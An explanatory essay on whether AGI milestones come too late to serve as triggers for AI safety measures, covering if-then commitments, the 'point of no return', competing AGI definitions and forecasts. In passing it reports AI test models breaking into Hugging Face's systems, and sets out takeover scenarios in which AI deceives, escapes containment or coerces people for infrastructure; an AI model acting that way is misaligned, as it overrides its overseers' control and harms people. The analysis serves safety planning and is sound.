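# Whether general AGI milestones arrive too late to trigger changes in AI safety strategy

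## Milestones, triggers and the time needed to respond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary. The field of AI safety tries to prevent advanced AI from causing large-scale harm through misuse, accidents, or systems pursuing unintended goals. Many people in the field have one plan for the present and another for when AGI arrives or is near. At that point, a researcher might plan to move from theory to practical safeguards, a company to tighten its computer security, and a campaigner to press for emergency legislation.

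Plans of this kind may be wrong to assume that AGI will arrive before the danger does, or soon after it begins. An AI system does not have to match people at everything to speed up AI research, break into computer networks or sway opinion on a mass scale. If systems can do these things before AGI arrives, anyone who waits for AGI will start late. How late is too late depends on several intervals that are easy to confuse.

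### From milestone to action

A milestone is a state of AI capability or use, described so that people can judge whether AI has reached it. "AI does every desk job as well as the people who do it now" is a general milestone, because it requires human-level ability across many kinds of task. "AI breaks into well-defended networks without human help" is a risk-linked milestone, because it requires only the abilities that one danger depends on.

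A milestone becomes a trigger when someone ties a change of plan to it in advance. A forecast that AI will soon reach the milestone can also serve as a trigger. The best-known triggers in AI policy are if-then commitments. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, describes their form: if a model has a certain capability, development or deployment must halt until certain protections are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls the capability a tripwire and gives the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction.

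A milestone is a trigger only if someone has committed in advance to respond to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment a cautious person might have written in 2020: to pause if AI behaves deceptively, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some degree of agency. AI has since met these conditions, but AI companies had no such policies in 2020, so no one was obliged to pause.

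Resolving a milestone means officially judging that AI has met it. The organisers of a forecasting question do this, and a panel of experts might do it when money in a contract depends on the answer. Resolution can come long after the event. Detection lag, by contrast, is the time between AI reaching a milestone and the people who must act learning of it. Staff at an AI company may know months before any outside judge rules, but knowing early doesn't help if the people who must act have promised to wait for the ruling.

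Testing adds to the lag. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, explained why in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to give it increasingly hard tasks until it fails, but companies' published results can end up loosely describing what the model happened to do. Testers also run out of hard tasks. METR built research problems meant to take an expert eight hours, and by early 2025 models were already doing about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that developers might have to base some triggers on patterns of use or incident reports instead. This would avoid the shortage of tests, but it would reveal an ability only after people had begun to use it.

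### How long a change of course takes

Response time is the time between deciding to change strategy and the change taking effect. It varies greatly with the kind of change.

Moving researchers to another problem is one of the fastest changes of strategy. The head of a safety team can reassign ten people in a day, and useful results might follow within a few months, once they have read the literature, rewritten their code and obtained computing power. This estimate holds only if they already have the right skills. If the new problem requires specialists who are still students, the response will take several years.

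Hardening a laboratory's security is slower. The usual aim is to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Many company policies follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its lower levels match ordinary commercial practice, and its third level is meant to keep out criminal hacking groups. The levels above that are meant to defend against states, though experts disagree about whether a company could hold out against a determined one. Painter recalled hearing that a firm of 30 people might have to halt its research and put all its staff on security to reach the required level. Months would be an optimistic guess for that, and a year or two seems more likely for the upper levels.

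Delay is also unusually harmful here, because defences finished even a week after a model's weights are stolen can protect only the laboratory's future models. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Passing a law takes longest, at least in ordinary times. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations due to apply later. Officials have to draft a text, legislators have to agree on it, a regulator has to hire people who understand the subject, and companies need time to comply. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but relying on this means assuming that legislators will recognize the emergency.

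None of these durations is fixed, because people can do part of the work in advance. A legislator can have a bill ready, and a laboratory can buy equipment before it needs it. Painter observed that companies also prepare early. Once managers see in writing that missing safeguards could hold up their next model, they hire security and safety staff sooner than they otherwise would. On that account, a trigger leads companies to prepare before AI gets close to the milestone.

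### The point of no return

All this matters only if there is a deadline. The usual description of that deadline comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that people should plan their careers around the point of no return, the date after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. That date could fall years before any AI holds political power or any company deploys a superhuman system. Kokotajlo therefore thought that people who expected AI to take over in, say, fifteen years were mistaken to treat all fifteen as time they had to work with.

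In one of his three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). Rivals will soon build and deploy their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The only thing strong enough to oppose an unaligned system would be another unaligned system. The conquest might take years, but the people worried about it can no longer change the outcome.

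In the second example, many weak and narrow AIs, rather than a superhuman system, have spread through the economy, and capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. So much money depends on the growth that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it or to keep AI out of positions of power. The people who see the problem wish they had done the research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was still small.

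In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public argument so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, and the factions with the most money and data hold everyone's attention. Kokotajlo added that the community of people worried about AI might itself fall apart, or get worse at telling what is true.

In all three stories, a general milestone would give no warning or would give it only at the very end. In the second and third, AI has not reached human level across the board by the time the chance to act has gone. In the first, it has, but in secret, so outsiders waiting for an announcement would hear nothing until too late. Because these are stories, they show only that this order of events is possible.

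Kokotajlo cited in support the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about catastrophes in general in an interview published as *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord was explaining his estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. Because some disasters, such as climate change, have long-delayed effects, he preferred to date a catastrophe to "the time when you can do something about it". In his asteroid example, the existential catastrophe happens at the last point when people could still launch a deflection programme or start storing food in time to have enough, even though everyone is still alive then.

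Two months after his first post, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return might come before one popular milestone, a sharp acceleration of world economic growth. Both result from advances in AI, he wrote, but each follows the relevant advance after its own lag. Firms must design products, build factories and displace older competitors before the world economy accelerates. An unaligned AI could take much less time to get past the people who might stop it, because it might only have to persuade officials that a small group of worried researchers is paranoid.

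Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Anyone who waited for growth to accelerate before resisting would have been a century and a half late. He warned against relying on the analogy and acknowledged that the point of no return could just as well come with the acceleration or years after it. In a later review of the post, however, he said that it would probably come before the acceleration, and that most of the risk from AI lay in the cases where it did.

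### One date or a gradual loss

A reader commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the forum LessWrong accepted its practical lesson but objected that a point of no return is a feature of someone's plan, not of the world. The reader gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what someone means to stop it with. If they use a net that holds up to some limit X, the last useful moment comes X/9.8 seconds into the fall, and a stronger net makes it later.

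The same reader doubted that people lose their influence over AI in any single event. They lost a little when OpenAI launched, and a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not put aside his other work to focus on alignment. Similar losses could be traced back as far as the ancient Greeks. The decline is long and has many causes, so a single date can only approximate it.

Kokotajlo had conceded much of this in the post, writing that people might lose influence gradually over several years and might have begun to lose it already. In the follow-up he repeated that the point of no return "probably won't literally be a day". The critic replied that these remarks were an afterthought in a post whose title refers to a date. In the thread Kokotajlo agreed with the substance and narrowed his definition. He measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no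 return comes when most of that is gone, however much they had lost earlier. He offered to label the idea a toy model if he revised the post.

The critic seems right that there is no single, sharp point of no return, but the concept is still useful. Ord's asteroid example has two deadlines, one for deflecting the asteroid and another for storing food, and this causes no confusion. A planner can use a date for the point of no return as long as the date is tied to a stated response and treated as approximate.

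### The timing condition

The pieces now fit together. A trigger is in time if the date on which AI reaches the milestone, plus the detection lag, plus the response time, falls no later than the point of no return. In symbols:

M + D + R ≤ P

M is the date on which AI reaches the milestone, whether or not anyone notices. D, the detection lag, is the time from M until the people who must act know. R, the response time, runs from then until their action takes effect, so it includes any time a law spends awaiting enforcement. P, the point of no return, is the last date on which that response would still substantially reduce the risk.

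To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI reaches a milestone in January 2030, the people concerned find out four months later, and the point of no return is January 2032. A research team that needs three months to change direction is working on the new problem by August 2030, with 17 months to spare. A laboratory that needs eighteen months to harden its security finishes in November 2031, with two months to spare. A law that needs three years takes effect in May 2033, sixteen months late. For the law to take effect in time, its backers would have had to choose a milestone that AI reached by September 2028. Whether AGI comes too late therefore depends on which change of strategy it is meant to trigger.

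Nobody knows P, and M is uncertain too, so we can only estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Choosing an earlier milestone makes it more likely to hold, but means acting on poorer information and perhaps on a false alarm. When AI improves faster, M and P both come sooner and the gap between them tends to shrink, while D and R depend largely on committees, hiring and parliamentary calendars, which do not speed up to match.

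One possible remedy is to slow AI down. Axios, in *First look* (2026), reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to 2040. The group would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare. That is true for work already under way, but a plan that waits for a trigger may not benefit. If a delay postpones both the milestone and the point of no return by five years, the law in the example is still sixteen months late. To help such a plan, the delay has to lengthen the time between the milestone and the point of no return, or the extra openness has to shorten the detection lag.

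## What general AGI definitions require before they are met

The date M in the timing condition is hard to pin down for AGI because people disagree about what an AI must be able to do to qualify. Two technology executives suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that no generally accepted test exists. Researchers do have several written definitions. Forecasts for when some of them will be met range from 2027 to 2116, partly because some definitions require far more than others.

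### The latest requirement sets the date

A general definition usually amounts to a list of abilities. An AI qualifies only when it has all of them, so it qualifies on the day it gains the last one, however early it gained the rest. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the dates on which AI gains each of n abilities, then

T(general) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A danger usually needs only some of the abilities, and its date is the latest among those few. Here are six abilities with invented dates:

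| Ability | Invented date |
|---|---|
| Building large software projects | March 2027 |
| Designing and running experiments | January 2028 |
| Holding a natural spoken conversation | June 2028 |
| Remembering and learning over weeks of work | September 2030 |
| Understanding diagrams and video as well as an adult | May 2031 |
| Assembling objects with a robot hand | January 2034 |

Suppose the danger is AI that does AI research by itself, and that this requires only software skill and the ability to run experiments. The danger then arrives in January 2028, six years before AGI in January 2034. Removing the robot hand from the AGI requirements brings AGI forward to May 2031 and cuts the gap to three years and four months. The gap is also that long if the robot hand stays but AI research turns out to require long-term memory too, because the danger then arrives in September 2030. The length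 of the gap therefore depends largely on which abilities come last and whether the danger requires them.

If each ability independently has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that both research abilities have arrived by then is 0.8², or 64%, and the chance that all six have is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real abilities tend to improve together because they depend on the same chips and training methods, so the true gap between these chances would be smaller.

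A dangerous capability arrives no later than AGI if the definition of AGI includes every skill that capability requires, at the level required. A definition can set that level too low. For example, breaking into a well-defended network takes far more skill than most educated adults have, so an AI could match an educated adult at everything and still be unable to do it.

The investor Nathan Benaich applies the latest-requirement rule to his own forecasts. His annual *State of AI Report* includes predictions for the coming year, and when a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that, by this standard, two of the previous year's ten predictions came true, five came partly true and three failed. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition to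 grade it against.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because it says "most", this definition is more lenient than one that requires every ability on a list. If AI needed only four of the six abilities in the table, it would qualify in September 2030, more than three years before it could assemble anything.

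But "most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours worked or wages paid, and each measure could give a different date. The definition also doesn't exclude manual work such as nursing, building and cooking, so meeting it might require capable robots unless the reader counts only office work.

The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of AGI definition and concludes that whether the economic ones have been met can't be settled until there is evidence of AI replacing human labour. Employment and growth figures trail well behind the ability itself, so it could take a long time to detect.

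Apart from manual work, autonomy is the requirement most likely to be met last. At the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replied in January 2026 that it did not, because it couldn't yet do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents often failed at long, open-ended projects, while beating experts at one-off tasks, because they were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

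*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), adopted a definition close to OpenAI's. It found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power forecast AGI in the 2030s, though the forecasts it gathered do not all use the same definition.

### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and both spell out what a system must do. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the weaker one. A single system must:

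- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with a program and a person and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
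- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 of its rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question replaces all four. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduce its criteria, under which a single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask hard questions chosen to expose the machine;
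- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions covering many academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

Both questions also require a unified system, meaning a single program that does everything rather than a bundle of specialist programs. It must be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for instance. For the stronger question, Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was designed well enough to count.

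The written tests are unlikely to delay the resolution of either question. The weaker question's hardest requirements may have little to do with ability. Companies train their chatbots to say they are machines and to refuse certain requests, so a judge can identify one by asking for something it won't do. Modern models train on so much of the internet that few developers could show theirs had seen fewer than ten SAT papers, and no company earns anything by showing that its AI has mastered a 1984 video game. The weaker question could therefore stay open long after AI could do everything the question was designed to measure. For the stronger question, the model car requirement is the most likely to be met last, since it is the only one that needs a robot.

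Neither Metaculus question had resolved by July 2026. The median forecast for the weaker question was then 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For the stronger question, the median was 8 November 2030 and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

These medians move a good deal. In October 2025 they were October 2027 and June 2033. A Metaculus listing from about June 2026 gave June 2028 and February 2033, and the stronger question's median has since moved more than two years earlier in a short time. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the stronger question with the same criteria and has shown an expected year of 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can pull upwards, but it does suggest that forecasts can differ even when the wording is identical.

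Metaculus users also estimate how long superintelligence will take to follow the weaker milestone, and their median in July 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the stronger question's date. Adding medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid, particularly when 357 people answered one and about 1,800 the other. Still, the sum illustrates how forecasts could place a demanding AGI milestone after the superintelligence it was supposed to give warning of.

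### Every task and every occupation

The best-known survey on the subject is now mainly of historical interest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about human-level AI in two ways, first as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and second as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both versions, they told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it.

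The respondents' combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so.

Grace and colleagues did not know the reason but suggested several. Respondents might have pictured physical work when they thought of jobs but not when they thought of tasks, or they might have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

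Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Those asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. The answers from researchers asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34 years.

Since this was a survey, nobody has to rule on whether AI has met either definition. Respondents did suggest which occupations would be among the last to be automated, and the largest group of answers, 91, named jobs in computing and mathematics. They also expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI put forward a proposed solution to one of them in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. One of OpenAI's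 internal models had produced the solution. The survey's dates are no longer a good guide, but it remains the clearest evidence of how much a small change of wording can change a forecast.

### Better than nine professionals in ten

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a newer definition meant to remove the ambiguity. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

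This definition doesn't require robots and allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in any job, but not at a whole job. An AI that outperformed nearly everyone in law, finance and engineering would not be AGI if psychotherapists were still better at their work. The last requirement to be met would probably be the desk job that is hardest for AI, unless the cost limit took longer.

The definition also requires commercial availability, so an unreleased system could speed up its owner's research, or be stolen, without counting towards it. OpenAI, for example, described the internal model behind its proposed Navier–Stokes solution as more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released.

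The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers estimate the timing condition's M plus at least part of the detection lag. Assuming this happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047 under the same assumption. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050.

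These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress badly and AI experts less so. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The median had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

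Someone who underestimated AI progress on software could still be right about its progress on psychotherapy. A definition of AGI that covers every office job isn't met until AI can do the last of them, and fast progress on the others may not make that happen sooner.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. Following a widely used theory of human intelligence, it divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. An AI that scores 100% is AGI, regardless of its physical skills.

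GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. It could not, for example, recall what someone had told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most significant bottleneck, so it seems the most likely requirement to be met last. They did not predict when a system would score 100%, but in October 2025 they judged it unlikely within a year.

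The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a system. Different people can publish different scores, and readers can decide whose judgement to trust. This removes the need for a committee, but it also means there may never be a ruling on whether a system meets the definition. In August 2026, the website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

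A total can hide a serious weakness. *A Definition of AGI* itself warns that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area and compares several ways of combining the ten scores. The usual way to do this is with a generalised mean:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

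Each s is an ability's score as a share of its maximum. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. Lower values of p give more weight to weak abilities. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and GPT-5's total falls to zero because it scores zero on one ability. As p falls without limit, the total approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The measure then behaves like the latest-requirement rule, because only improving the weakest ability can raise it.

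Some required abilities have no obvious connection to danger. The test of speed includes drawing circles with a mouse, and the test of hearing includes keeping a musical beat. An AI could design a cyberattack without being able to do either. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several other kinds of AI, including one that can run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure and one that can do all of AI research without people. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so their definition of AGI was not meant to predict when those dangers will arrive.

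### An AI population that needs no people

In her January 2026 article disputing that AGI had arrived, Cotra proposed a milestone more demanding than any of these, a completely self-sufficient AI population. In such a population, the AI systems and the machinery around them could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

This takes much more than mental ability. The AIs would have to run power stations, repair buildings and replace worn-out chips. To grow, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make new chips, build facilities to house them, and find new materials as old ones ran short. Someone must already have built the necessary robots and put AI in charge of them, so an AI that could do all this only in principle would not be enough.

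Cotra prefers self-sufficient AI to AGI as a forecasting milestone, partly because phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" are easy to interpret differently and to water down. People can picture a world in which machines carry on alone, so they are less likely to think they agree when they mean different things. The milestone also relates to the danger that concerns her, since an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would not survive. Thinking about how an AI might try to become self-sufficient also suggests signs to watch for in current models.

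People might not know when AI had become able to manage without them, because the only conclusive test would require everyone to die. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and no one is sure whether AI needs them to.

In January 2026, Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In a debate with her, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, gave a median of 50 years and thought it might never happen. They disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra believes that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI would soon make them useful. Lee thinks that engineers are far from building a robot hand as good as a human one, or a machine that runs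 for years without expensive repairs, and that producing enough of these robots would take ten to twenty years after the first working prototype. He added that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads.

Physical work would probably come last on either view, and most of it has little bearing on whether an AI can do harm. Cotra thought AI could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for manual labour, so she warned against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before introducing measures to align and control AI. She called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expected weaker versions to matter more for policy, such as a population of AIs that depends on a small number of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee agreed that a version like this could come a decade or more before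 full self-sufficiency, but thought it would require tens of millions of people.

### Definitions years apart

Ranking these definitions by their forecast dates would mix differences in wording with differences between forecasters. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population by about 2036, well before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI that can do every desk job, because she expects faster AI progress than they do. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data and definition.

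Comparisons within one group are safer, and they still show large gaps. Metaculus forecasters put about three years between their two questions, and in 2023, AI researchers put 69 years between tasks and occupations. The same systems can also meet one definition and fail another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Of the families of definitions he tested it against, the claim held under the one based on task performance but failed under those based on human psychology and on the ability to learn new skills. He did all the scoring himself, but the definitions plainly measure different things.

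Anyone who argues that AGI comes too late to be a useful trigger has to say which definition of AGI they mean. Someone who plans to change course when the weaker Metaculus question resolves may be waiting until 2027, while someone who waits for the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition to be met may be waiting until 2050. Showing that the second plan is too slow would be very weak evidence that the first is also too slow.

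## The argument that general milestones come too late

The case against waiting for AGI combines four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Some dangerous changes require only part of the human range of abilities.
2. AI will gain that part before it gains the rest.
3. AI does not reach a general milestone until it has gained the rest.
4. Useful responses take long enough for the gap between those two dates to matter.

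If all four claims are true, waiting for a general milestone means acting too late. The last claim is stricter than it looks, because a two-year gap matters only for a response that would work if people started it at the beginning of the gap but fail if they started at the end. The gap makes no difference to a response that is quick enough to work in both cases or too slow to work in either.

### Dangers that need only some abilities

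The standard example is the automation of AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, called full automation a Rubicon beyond which the future is nearly impossible to forecast. AI could reach that point without being able to nurse a patient or fit a kitchen. The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that automating research requires even a single all-round system. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, describes specialised tools that each automate some routine task, which researchers link into automated workflows. If Drexler is right, AI research could speed up a great deal without any machine that resembles a general intelligence.

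The worst outcomes may need much more. An AI that killed everyone would first have to be self-sufficient, which would take nearly every human skill and many robots. Taking control of a country also seems to require breadth, because it involves judging rivals, winning allies and keeping institutions running. Ord gave a reason to think that intelligence alone would not be enough in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He compared a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to an exceptionally bright new graduate. The AI might be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but nobody would make it chief executive of Apple, because it would lack experience, relationships and other people's trust.

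However, nobody who has seized power has been self-sufficient. Dictators rely on other people for food and electricity. Cotra suggested that an AI could get some of the infrastructure it needed by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is also less reassured than Ord by the limits of training in a data centre. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argued that a system trained entirely this way could still have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

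The point of no return may also come well before AI can carry out a takeover. Ord pointed out that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If automated research makes progress accelerate sharply, the first laboratory to automate research could gain a lead of many years' worth of progress. Its rivals and its government might then be unable to catch up or intervene, even though its AI could not yet run a country. So the claim that AI can pose some dangers by matching only some human abilities looks sound, provided those dangers include changes that make a catastrophe hard to prevent as well as the catastrophe itself.

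### Whether the dangerous abilities come first

AI may acquire software skill early, but research takes more than that. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, an essay by an AI researcher, lists other abilities that real automated research would test, including handling very long tasks and continual learning. Cotra named much the same weaknesses in explaining why AI agents fail at long projects. If AI research automation and AGI both depend on the same few missing skills, they could arrive together.

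*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a 2026 test by Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues. They found two finished but unpublished AI papers, so no agent could have seen the results. They gave leading AI agents each paper's research question, thousands of dollars for computing and six days to write a paper. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both outright.

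The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed approach. In response to objections in their own automated reviews, they added caveats to the paper and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

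This is good evidence that these agents lacked judgement, but it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team said newer models or better supporting software might change the result, and planned to repeat the test regularly.

Agents that can't run a project can still do large parts of one. How much this speeds up the project depends on how much of the work is left for people, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at their old pace, the project goes just under twice as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, the project goes about nine times as fast. A modest speed-up could therefore come well before AI can learn on the job, while an extreme one might not come until it can.

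Even if research needs all the missing mental skills, many definitions of AGI would still take longer to meet, because they also require abilities such as using robot hands or having a psychotherapist's manner, which have little to do with training a language model. Ord lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together among 14 common mistakes about AGI forecasts. He thinks a superintelligence might take from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, he said, but they couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet. On Ord's account, a definition that covers every occupation might not be met until many years after AI had become far more intelligent than any person.

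Others expect a much shorter gap. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI self-improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. If such an explosion happens, AI might meet even a demanding general definition soon after it automates research.

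AGI wouldn't be a good trigger even if the gap were short. If AGI and the danger arrive on the same day, waiting for AGI gives no advance warning. A plan that waits can still succeed, but only if there is enough time to respond after the danger arrives and before the point of no return.

### Definitions that AI meets early

A loose definition of AGI doesn't have this problem, because AI can meet it early. *2026*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, declared that "AGI is here, now" on the grounds that agents able to work on long tasks are AGI in practice. The novelist Robin Sloan, in a passage posted by Willison (2026), also said that AGI had arrived, and that we would never know exactly when. Sloan emphasized the word "general" because language models had turned out to be good for a great many purposes, while earlier landmark systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo,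 were each built for one.

These definitions are reasonable, and AI can meet them without having the last few abilities. But they don't help someone who has been waiting for AGI before changing course. If Sequoia's definition is right, that person should have acted by the beginning of 2026, and otherwise they are still waiting for something more demanding. A useful general definition would have to be one that AI hasn't met yet but will meet in time. The weaker Metaculus question might qualify, but nobody designed it with a danger in mind, so it would be luck if AI met it in time.

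Loose definitions also let people who stand to gain from announcing AGI decide when it has arrived. AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and a company that declares success may attract customers, staff and investment. If a government tied emergency powers to such an announcement, the company would decide when those powers were used.

### Quick responses and slow ones

Some responses, such as pausing training, take very little time. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company paused training afterwards. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that it was unclear whether the pause covered every model or only one.

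There is even a case for acting late on purpose. Alexander recalled people arguing in 2023 that a pause would be most valuable near the end, when AI was good enough to help with alignment research and even six months would help a lot. Introducing another interview with Cotra, Wiblin said that every major AI company similarly plans to use powerful AI to make AI safe once it becomes dangerous. Political leaders may also respond faster as the danger gets closer. Ord expects that leaders who now have to take the threat on trust will eventually be able to see it in the systems around them. He thinks this could make it possible for the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence.

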